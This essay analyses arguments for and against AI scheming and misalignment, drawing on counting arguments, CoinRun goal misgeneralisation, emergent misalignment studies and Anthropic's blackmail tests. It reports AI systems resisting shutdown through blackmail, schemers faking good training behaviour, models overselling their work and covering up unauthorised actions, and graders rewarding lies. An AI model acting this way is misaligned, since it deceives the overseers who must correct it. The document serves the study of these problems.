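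The target in *AGI Ruin* is much wider than an exact match to human values. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that completed one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He also guesses that a textbook from 100 years in the future would let people build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. The textbook wouldn't change the share of possible minds that have good goals, so the difficulty must lie mainly in what developers don't know.

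*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) combines both kinds of argument. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". *IABIED Book Review*, posted in January 2026, explains their confidence by comparing it to that of someone who has no idea which lottery ticket will win but is almost certain that theirs won't. Lottery organisers try to give every ticket the same chance, though, while AI developers try to make some outcomes much more likely than others. The review therefore adds a second part to the book's case, that developers aim poorly with present methods.

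The book's online resources explain why the aim might be poor. According to *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was …*, an AI that learned to paint a barn red might have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Any of these would get the barn painted but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* adds that training builds such drives from shallow rules of thumb.

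This is a claim about training, but we can't tell from a list of possible motives how likely each one is. Developers can also rule out some motives. If they train the AI to paint some barns dull brown with nobody watching, a liking for bright colours or approving looks no longer explains its success.

### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the most careful version of the argument. It defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had earlier described the same idea with figures from Christianity. In his analogy, there is only one Christ, who wants exactly what God wants. There are more Martin Luthers, who follow the Bible and can understand it in several equivalent ways. There are a huge number of Blaise Pascals, who obey because they fear punishment and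 can otherwise care about anything.

Carlsmith imagines developers who reward an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period whose results count in training. An AI that isn't scheming does well only if it wants those coins, something closely linked to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and would collect coins until it could pursue that goal. Many more goals can therefore produce a successful schemer than a successful AI of any other kind.

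Carlsmith does not accept what he calls the strict counting argument, which concludes from the number of possible schemer goals that training will probably produce a schemer. Most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, but factories still build cars. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to offset that ratio. Carlsmith roughly estimates that training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

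However, this works only if something in training separates schemers from other models. If both kinds earn the same reward, extra training steps may not favour either. Carlsmith hopes schemers will do slightly worse, because they spend some of their computation on plotting.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so unless we have a strong reason to think training avoids them all, we should take the possibility seriously. Carlsmith admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. He put the overall chance of scheming at about 25%.

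Both versions assume that scheming would serve a wide range of goals. *Scheming AIs* also questions this. A schemer needs its goal to survive training, but training keeps changing the network. Carlsmith compares this to someone who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine adjusts their brain to make them stack better. By the end, they might be obsessed with bricks or prefer very different charities.

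Katja Grace pointed out a related difficulty to Carlsmith. If schemers with different goals all behave alike in training, the reward does not keep any one goal fixed. A schemer's goal might gradually change from making paperclips to making staples, in which case scheming would not have protected the original goal. Many goals lead to the same behaviour, which makes schemers numerous but also weakens their reason to scheme.

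Some AIs might not mind such changes. For example, an AI might want AIs in general to have power, whatever they do with it. But only some goals are like this, so anyone who relies on them can no longer say that almost any goal would lead to scheming.

### The principle of indifference

The strict argument depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that this principle is false. A die lands on each face one time in six because its makers designed it to. It can take any orientation as it falls, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner. The principle can also give any event a 50% chance if we divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

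Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument has the same fault, because it counts "ways" of becoming a schemer without defining them. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

A puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand shows the problem. A triangle with three equal sides has its corners on a circle, and someone randomly draws a chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

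| How to choose the chord | When it is longer than a side | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | If one point is at a corner of the triangle, the other falls on the third of the circle between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius | The point is less than half the radius from the centre | 1/2 |
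| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord | The point is inside a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

All three methods spread probability evenly, but over different sets of possibilities. In May 2026 a LessWrong contributor used the puzzle to argue that counting AI goals also gives no definite answer until someone specifies how training selects among them.

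Bertrand's answers differ by a factor of two at most, but the gap can be far larger in many dimensions. Suppose we pick a random point in a 100-dimensional ball. If all distances from the centre are equally likely, the point has a 50% chance of being closer to the centre than to the surface. If regions of equal volume are equally likely, the chance is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰.

One commenter on the 2026 post answered that friendly goals would be rare under almost any natural probability distribution, unless someone built a lot of specific information into the distribution. The commenter imagined a gigantic network with weights stored at a fixed precision. It has a finite number of possible weight settings, so a uniform distribution over them is well defined. Some of the settings might produce a superintelligence, but only a tiny share of those would be friendly.

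The writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments, but agreed that an even spread over weights was a reasonable starting point. The writer then compared it to biology, where perhaps hardly any of the DNA that could produce an organism at least as clever as a mouse would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution produced many clever animals with legs, because it didn't sample DNA evenly.

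The commenter is probably right about random networks, but training adds the kind of specific information that the claim excludes. Training also accounts for nearly all the difference between the commenter's own guesses, which they described as the first numbers that came to mind. They gave a random superintelligent network a 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly, a network built from a pretrained model about 20%, and one that had also gone through post-training about 50%.

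The two also disagreed about whether to give a probability when so little is known about the process. The writer preferred not to. The commenter proposed a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence spares humanity and costs one cent if it doesn't, and argued that anyone who would take it has at least a rough probability in mind. The writer accepted this, but still thought that counting tends to make people overconfident.

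### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that people can't easily do without something like the principle of indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and there are no clues, it seems sensible to suspect each of them only slightly, even though nobody designed the town to make its residents equally likely to commit murder. Carlsmith asked what rule Belrose and Pope would use instead.

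In his main example, Bob went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Since we don't know what Bob likes, it would be odd to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he spent an afternoon playing golf, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. We would have guessed wrong about his afternoon if we had relied on the number of venues, but that is little evidence about what he ate.

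Carlsmith applies this to the count that wrongly predicts memorisation. He thinks it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained such networks. We now know that training tends to avoid it. To argue that training also tends to avoid scheming, critics need to name something that training favours and schemers lack. If they name simplicity, they must also show that schemers are less simple.

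Carlsmith agrees that counting matters much less if there is good evidence about what training favours. If we learn that Bob loves Mexican food and hates Chinese food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters for predicting where he will eat. The hazy argument gives a reason to investigate scheming, but a fairly modest amount of direct evidence could outweigh it.

### Do AIs have a slot for goals?

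The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to save the principle of indifference by restricting it. He argues that if one thing explains another, we should spread our initial probabilities evenly over the possibilities for the first. This might justify counting possible goals if an AI had a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursued whatever the slot contained. The goal would then explain the behaviour, so we could treat all possible goals as equally likely.

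Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a design. An engine that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its present one. Networks usually do better when trained as a whole for a task than when assembled from separate, reusable parts. Belrose and Pope think talk of an AI's goal is mostly a convenient way to describe its behaviour.

They add that a system can have an explicit inner objective without pursuing it dangerously. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model suggests many possible operations and a second network picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system considered an enormous number of plans, it might choose one that exploited errors in the second network, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. It probably wouldn't blackmail the hospital, because the second network was trained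 on past medical plans, and there's no reason that training would make it give blackmail an exceptionally good score.

Carlsmith answered that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and knows the flight will take him. If an AI plans as deliberately as that, it has goals in more than a loose sense. Carlsmith also thinks an AI's goals will probably be messy and hard to separate from its skills. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger idea if AIs had goals only in a loose sense.

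Someone could count the ways an AI might behave in new situations even if it has no goal slot. But the count for addition was of this kind, and it went wrong because it gave every possible set of answers equal weight. Without the slot, there is less reason to expect a count of goals to be more accurate.

### Aiming at a distant target

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill objected that we can infer little about which goals are likely from the share of goals that are good. Most directions in which someone could fire a gun miss the target, but that hardly matters if they are aiming at it.

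Rogero replied in *Against Muddling Through* that if the target is beyond the Moon and MacAskill is aiming a musket, we can confidently predict a miss. Rogero accepts that we can't predict an AI's goals from complexity, but thinks complexity indicates which goals an AI won't have by accident and how sophisticated a method developers would need to produce them on purpose.

The Moon is no smaller a target than many that people hit. Seen from the Earth, it covers about 1/200,000 of all possible directions. A round target 90 centimetres wide covers the same share from 100 metres away, and a good shot with a modern rifle can hit that almost every time. A musket can't hit the Moon, however well it is aimed, because its ball leaves the barrel at about half a kilometre per second or less and would need around 11 kilometres per second to get there.

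Rogero's reply is therefore a claim about developers' tools. Rogero sees two ways to align an AI with human values. Developers could write the values down, which philosophers have not managed in thousands of years, or they could make the AI want to work out what people value and act on it. The second way requires a training target that reliably produces this motive, and Rogero thinks no company has one. Rogero also thinks copying human behaviour isn't enough, because behaviour is only the surface of many conflicting drives.

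MacAskill's objection shows that having far more ways to miss than to hit doesn't by itself make a miss likely, and Rogero's reply doesn't change that. The remaining disagreement is about whether present training methods are accurate enough to hit a small target.

### The comparison with creationism

Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to those of creationists, who calculate that a working protein is too rare to arise by chance. The calculation leaves out selection, which keeps what works in each generation. It also leaves out the resemblance between working proteins. For example, the proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could make one by modifying the other.

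Gyges finds the same mistake in a 2024 argument that learning from data can't produce human-like intelligence. The argument starts from an estimate that a 15-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations, but nearly all of these are nonsense that any sensible method would skip. Gyges notes that similar reasoning would imply that phone autocorrect is impossible.

According to Gyges, AI developers also search from where they already are, starting with human writing and existing models, and they can study each model before they build the next. Gyges therefore considers the number of minds they could never reach irrelevant, and calls the opposite view "doom of the gaps" because it treats whatever we don't yet understand about AI as a reason to expect catastrophe.

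This criticism is fair to arguments that rely on numbers alone, including the lottery comparison, but less fair to *AGI Ruin*. Gyges treats "unbounded degrees of freedom" as just another statement about the size of a space, while Yudkowsky combines it with a claim about which errors training can correct.

The comparison also overlooks that evolution only had to produce organisms that survive and reproduce, and a great many kinds do. Developers want a particular kind of motive, and they can select for it only as far as it shows in a model's behaviour. Gradual steps help them if those steps reward good motives, but not if they reward only the appearance of good motives.

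### Does simplicity bias defeat the argument?

Duncan Sabien explained the book's argument to a general audience with an allegory about shapes. A teal shape stands for what an AI is trained to do, and a black shape stands for the AI that results. Many complicated black shapes pass the same test equally well, so the programmers can't expect to get the one they had in mind. Sabien noted afterwards that he had no room in the piece to discuss Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

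Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer who also fears that AI will kill everyone, objected that this omission was too important to leave for later. Neural networks favour simple functions, so the black shapes aren't equally likely, no matter how many pass the test. Anyone who expects a bad outcome has to explain why the simplest function that fits the data would be bad.

Sabien accepted that the bias is real and gives some hope, but doubted it is strong enough to solve the problem. We should assume that nobody knows how to choose the right training data until someone makes a convincing case that they do. Sabien also compared training unfavourably with dog breeding, where breeders start with an animal whose main traits they already know. Davis replied that breeders have far less control. Developers can give a network billions of examples of what they want, and nobody could breed a dog to speak English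 as language models do.

Rogero sided with Sabien, arguing that if developers can't choose the right data, many simple functions might still fit the data they do choose. The simplest one might also look very strange to people, because the data contain patterns that people don't notice. Davis agreed that this happens. Image classifiers, for example, use patterns that help them predict correctly but mean nothing to a human viewer.

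But Davis insisted that this was a different argument from the one about many black shapes. Bad reasoning can reach a true conclusion, as in "All squares are quadrilaterals, all rectangles are quadrilaterals, therefore all squares are rectangles." If training were as unpredictable as the allegory suggests, it would be hard to explain how companies train useful assistants.

Davis sees more danger in cases where training works as it should but the data or rewards are wrong. People can read today's training text and get a fair idea of what a model will learn from it, but they will lose that ability when AIs train other AIs on machine-made data too quickly for anyone to check. Rogero answered that most companies plan to build superintelligence this way.

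Davis is right that simplicity bias removes the premise that all goals are equally likely, but Rogero is also right that this does not guarantee a good outcome, because the simplest function that fits might have a bad goal. The remaining disagreement is about what the training data and rewards favour, which researchers can investigate by changing them and observing the effect.

### Byrnes's version

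Davis had at first praised Belrose and Pope for showing that counting arguments about goals would also imply that networks can't generalise. Davis gave their essay a "very grudging" review score of +9, then lowered it to +1 after a comment from the researcher Steven Byrnes.

Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. If coin flips fill a computer's memory, a program that needs s particular bits appears with probability 2⁻ˢ, as in the coding theorem. Programs with short descriptions appear in more of the possible memory contents because they leave more bits free.

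A count weighted in this way doesn't predict memorisation, because a program that stores a separate answer to each training problem has to fix many more bits than one that adds.

Byrnes compares a program that contains the text "The goal is helpfulness" with one that contains only "The goal is" and reads the random bits that follow as its goal. Specifying the 11 letters of "helpfulness" takes about 52 bits, so the program with an arbitrary goal is about 3.7 quadrillion times as common. If the program already stored a million concepts, pointing to helpfulness would take only 20 bits, but a random pointer would still pick another concept 999,999 times in a million.

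Davis suggested that training would find the simplest goal compatible with the problems the AI had solved. Byrnes replied that for a sufficiently capable AI, every goal is compatible with those problems. An AI that wanted only to make everything black would still give the right answers in training, because that would give it the best chance of getting what it wanted later. So although the training data rule out wrong answers to addition problems, they can't rule out this goal.

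Another commenter defended a similar view, arguing that any count needs a way to weight the possibilities and that bad goals outweigh good ones under every reasonable weighting. Davis asked what counting adds when the conclusion depends so heavily on the weights. The commenter did not much like the term "counting argument" either. Suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be about 95% confident that its chance of landing heads is between 57% and 63%.

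This weighted version survives the objections to the principle of indifference, but it needs the extra premise that the AI can already plan, understand its training and see good behaviour as useful for almost any goal. Byrnes accepts that without this premise, counting gives negligible evidence of doom, and doubts that the premise describes even the best current language models well. Byrnes also accepts that deception takes extra computation, because the AI must track both the truth and its cover story. If training favours fast programs as well as short ones, that extra computation counts against schemers, though perhaps only slightly.

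The premise also has to hold at the right time. Early in training, a model can't yet scheme, so its goals must produce good behaviour directly. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith notes that the model's goals may therefore already be close to the intended ones by the time it can deceive its developers. Gradient descent could then turn it into a schemer only through tiny changes, each of which would have to improve its reward.

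Carlsmith considers this a serious but not decisive objection to some accounts of how scheming could arise. People once found it just as hard to believe that eyes could evolve in small steps. A model might also pick up a long-term goal by accident while it is still too weak to scheme, then start scheming once it understands its situation. If schemer goals are common enough, one of them may be closer to the model's current goal than the exact goal that would earn the highest reward honestly is.

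## Which result does training choose when several fit the data?

An honest helper and a schemer could give the same answers throughout training. This is an example of underdetermination, which also occurs in much simpler systems. Many rules fit the training data but differ on other cases, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

Suppose the training examples are 0 → 0 and 2 → 4. Doubling fits both, and so does squaring, but doubling turns 3 into 6 while squaring turns it into 9. For an ideal learner that starts with a probability for each rule, the examples leave the ratio between the two unchanged:

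P(doubling | examples) / P(squaring | examples) = P(doubling) / P(squaring)

A million more copies of the same examples would make no difference. One new example, 3 → 9, would rule out doubling, though other rules would still fit all three examples. Simplicity bias helps when the intended rule is the simplest one for the network, which may not be the one people find simplest.

### The coin at the end of the level

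An early demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still played skilfully but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin.

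In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. A score alone can hide this, because an agent that runs to the end of a level will often touch the coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, found that a trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

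Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error, and that doing so in more levels reduced it further. The 2023 replication used 100,000 training levels, so 2% would be 2,000 levels. An agent that ran for the end would miss the coin in perhaps 800 of those, so fewer than one training level in 100 would distinguish the two goals. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin stayed within the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent still learned to find coins anywhere.

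Critics of the counting argument are encouraged that agents trained with a few randomly placed coins learned to fetch coins in general. A huge number of other rules fit the same training set, including "fetch the coin in these particular levels and go right in all others". If training were equally likely to produce each of these rules, the random coins would not have helped in new levels. The agents presumably learned the general rule because it was simpler than a long list of exceptions.

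People who expect misalignment can point out that the designers of the coin experiment knew which two goals the agent might confuse, and could easily build levels to separate them. Separating "help people" from "look helpful to whoever is grading" is much harder, because the two goals call for different behavior when graders are mistaken, and graders can't label those cases correctly.

The coin result is evidence against the claim that too many goals fit the data for training to produce the intended one. But it doesn't show that 2% is enough in general. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region near the corner, going to the corner no longer worked perfectly even in training. The agents still relied on location until the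 region was quite large.

In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice came from the networks' bias.

A single training run can even produce two different results in the same agent. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose its moves and another that predicted its reward. The part that predicted reward had learned to give the highest value to positions next to the end wall. But the part that chose moves had learned to go right, and when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

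### Insecure code and broadly bad behaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model can learn much more than its examples show. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for computer code paired with answers that had security flaws. On unrelated questions, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money, or argued for wiping out humanity. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

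Models in two control experiments stayed aligned. One learned from secure code, and the other learned from insecure code that the users in the examples had requested for a computer security class. The code in the second control was just as flawed, so the effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the character of the assistant who wrote the code.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison with secure code in four model families. They asked each model the same eight questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

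| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

In every family, insecure code lowered the score far more than secure code. But secure code also lowered the score in the two Qwen models, by 11 and 5 points, so some of their decline probably comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

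The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each set made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training responded similarly, so the effect does not depend on fine-tuning undoing safety training.

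How strong the effect is depends heavily on the model and the test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The score is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model always misbehaves after fine-tuning. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models scored lowest, although the fine-tuning method may have changed too little of Qwen3.8, which has an unusual design, to have much effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, but they became more discriminatory. Domingues and colleagues trained each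 combination only once, so another run might give somewhat different scores.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, but finds that the result is very sensitive to minor properties of the data and suggests that these may account for part of the reported effect. They are hard to accept as a full explanation of the experiments with matched controls, but those experiments don't show that every narrow fault will spread.

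### Why the general solution can be easier

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why it tends to become bad in general instead. They added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other subjects, which produced models that were bad mainly at medical advice and so showed that the narrow solution exists. They compared the narrow and general solutions on efficiency and stability. A solution is more efficient if it reaches a lower training loss with the same size of change to the model, and more stable if disturbing it raises the loss less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the general solution was much easier to achieve on these measures.

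A simple calculation shows how gradient descent can favour a general solution. Suppose training has to raise a model's tendency to give bad medical advice, and this tendency is

10u + v

where u controls bad advice of every kind and v controls only bad medical advice. Both start at zero. The number 10 means that the model already has a strong internal signal for bad advice in general. To raise the tendency by 1, training could move u by 0.1 or v by 1. Gradient descent moves each in proportion to its slope, so u moves ten times as far as v, and each unit of u has ten times the effect. The general setting therefore produces about 99% of the change, although v alone would have fitted the medical examples equally well.

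Zhang and colleagues looked for a way around this by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for changing the size of the training steps over time. None of the runs was clearly better aligned on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. Apparent differences between the runs shrank as the researchers tested more answers. They tested only one model and one data set, so other methods might still find a narrower solution.

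Pretraining may explain why the general signal is so strong. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Among 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they found one they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, and insecure code or bad advice fits a malicious character better than a helpful one.

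*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open models to stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. Fine-tuning on those human-written texts did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. The training examples may need to show an assistant behaving badly, not just describe bad characters. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers disagree about the explanation. Some attribute the effect to personas, others to the intentions that the data imply or to the training process.

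The easiest target to reach is not always the one the training examples seem to describe. This can also work in developers' favour, if good behaviour in general is easier to learn than good behaviour in a list of particular cases. After Wang and colleagues made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. The models in *An Emergent Mirage* also recovered almost at once, but mostly because the good and bad examples differed in length, which is a reason for caution about such recoveries. When the researchers removed that difference, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

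### Teaching Claude why

In 2025 tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic had rewarded such behaviour by mistake, but concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in the training data. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests gave the model tools such as email. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which included many stories about dangerous AIs. It also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

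They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about values | About 30 million | 3% |
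| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Every example in the first set showed the AI doing the right thing in a situation much like the test, yet the misalignment rate fell by only seven percentage points. An AI might not cheat when it could because it thinks cheating is wrong, or because it is focused on something else. Examples that include the AI's reasons make the first explanation more likely, which may be why they worked better.

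Training on similar dilemmas also failed to improve the model's results on broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained on the advice examples had the best overall audit result of those compared, even though these examples look quite different from the test, since the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

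The misalignment rate depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing these examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

In another method, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, instead of on example conversations. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

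Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show the influence of earlier training even more directly. They trained two models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values. The alignment examples fitted both sets of values, so the earlier documents determined which set each model adopted. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) similarly finds that fine-tuning a model on one task can make the effects of its next fine-tuning spread more widely.

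These results show that alignment training can carry over to very different situations, but it often doesn't. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

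The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that only some methods carried over, and they tested mainly older or smaller models. They warn that Opus 4.5's score of zero on the blackmail tests doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

### How much information does post-training supply?

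A pass or fail grade carries at most one bit of information, so a million grades carry at most a million bits. A grade carries a full bit only when both results are equally likely beforehand. If a model already passes 99% of the time, a grade carries 0.08 bits on average. A person's choice of the better of two answers also carries at most one bit, and a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3.

A demonstration can carry much more information. If a model assigned a text probability p before training on it, the text carries −log₂ p bits for that model. A 500-token answer carries 500 bits if the model assigned each token a probability of one half. At that rate, the 3 million tokens of advice in *Teaching Claude Why* would carry 3 million bits, and the largest set of dilemmas would carry 85 million. The true figures could be lower or higher, depending on how well the model already predicted the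 text.

Most of these bits specify names, wording and the details of each story, which have little to do with values. The advice examples worked as well on the test as a set 28 times as large, and better on the audits, so the total number of bits is a poor guide to how much a model learns about good behaviour.

Rewards can also fail to distinguish the intended goal from another. In the original CoinRun training, every level gave the same reward for going right as for seeking the coin, so even a million rewards would carry no information about which goal the designers wanted.

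Training may need to do very little selection after pretraining. Wang and colleagues found 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, including one for a toxic persona. Naming one of them takes 21 bits, so 21 ideal pass or fail grades could pick out the toxic persona. They also trained another OpenAI model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. It received only scores, with no bad answers to copy, but still became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Good values may be just as easy to specify.

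At the other extreme, pretraining might supply nothing useful about values, so developers would have to specify everything. The rough upper limit for one person's values was 23 billion bits, based on the genome and a lifetime of memories. A few million bits of training data would then be far too little, although they would be ample in the first case.

Nobody yet knows where the real number lies between these extremes. Measuring it would require a reliable test for good motives, which researchers lack. The number depends on how closely a model's behaviour in one situation is tied to its behaviour in others.

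Before the extra training, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved well in 78% of the test runs. Suppose it faced 1,000 new dilemmas with the same chance of behaving well in each. Selecting a model that always behaved well would take 0.36 bits if one underlying disposition determined its behaviour in all of them, and about 358 bits if its behaviour in each were independent. Emergent misalignment suggests that behaviour in different situations can be closely linked, while Lindsey's experience with Claude suggests that the links are often weak.

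## Is competence an easier target than good values?

Developers try to make each new model both more capable and better behaved. Rogero predicts that if someone spent half of their resources on making an AI smarter and half on making it nicer, they would make much faster progress on "smart" than on "good". Rogero expects the same for most other ways of dividing the resources.

### Why competence might be easier

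Rogero gives two reasons. First, competence, unlike human values, has a short general description that many different systems can fit. Second, competence seems to be an "attractor state", because a process that rewards problem-solving tends to produce better problem-solvers. Rogero sees nothing similar that would pull a smart system, even one trained on human writing, towards kindness or humour. Rogero isn't sure which reason matters more.

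The first reason is the weaker one, because a short description doesn't make something easy to achieve. "Examine every possible continuation and choose the move that guarantees the best result" describes perfect chess, but no computer could finish the search. Competence in the real world also requires knowing an enormous number of facts, which is partly why language models need so much text. The second reason depends on what developers reward. If they rewarded good conduct in enough different situations, training might favour it as well as competence.

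Rogero takes up the prediction in *LLMs are badly misaligned*, the third post of *Against Muddling Through*, published on 5 October 2025. In the discussion of the next post, *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment*, Rogero (2025) adds that developers can train for competence but not for goodness, and that current models have misaligned goals to the extent that they have any.

Nobody has tested the prediction under equal effort. Rogero thinks it realistic that an AI company spends 5% of its resources on preventing AI from taking over. If the other 95% went to capabilities, capabilities would get 19 times as much effort, so we should expect them to advance faster even if the two problems were equally hard.

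### Checkable and uncheckable work

A stronger argument for the asymmetry is that competence is often easier to check than good values. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, or run a program to see whether it works. Developers rely on people or other models to judge whether an answer was honest or considerate, and both make mistakes.

Suppose a model fails to finish a task. If it admits this, graders approve 60% of the time. If it claims success, they catch the lie 30% of the time and approve the other 70%, so training favours lying. Collecting more grades doesn't help, because the graders keep making the same mistake.

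Developers can also recover more easily from failures of capability than from failures of values. If a new method makes a model worse at mathematics, they will notice and try another. But they may not get a second attempt if a model's bad motives show only once it is powerful.

Some evidence suggests that models behave worse where checking is harder. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, reports that models often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. This happens mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check. He says models often seem barely to try on conceptual work and writing, which no program can grade.

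But this evidence also shows that the division between checkable and uncheckable work doesn't match the one between competence and good values. Conceptual research takes competence, but it also suffers from poor feedback. Some good conduct is easy to check, such as leaving a test file unchanged.

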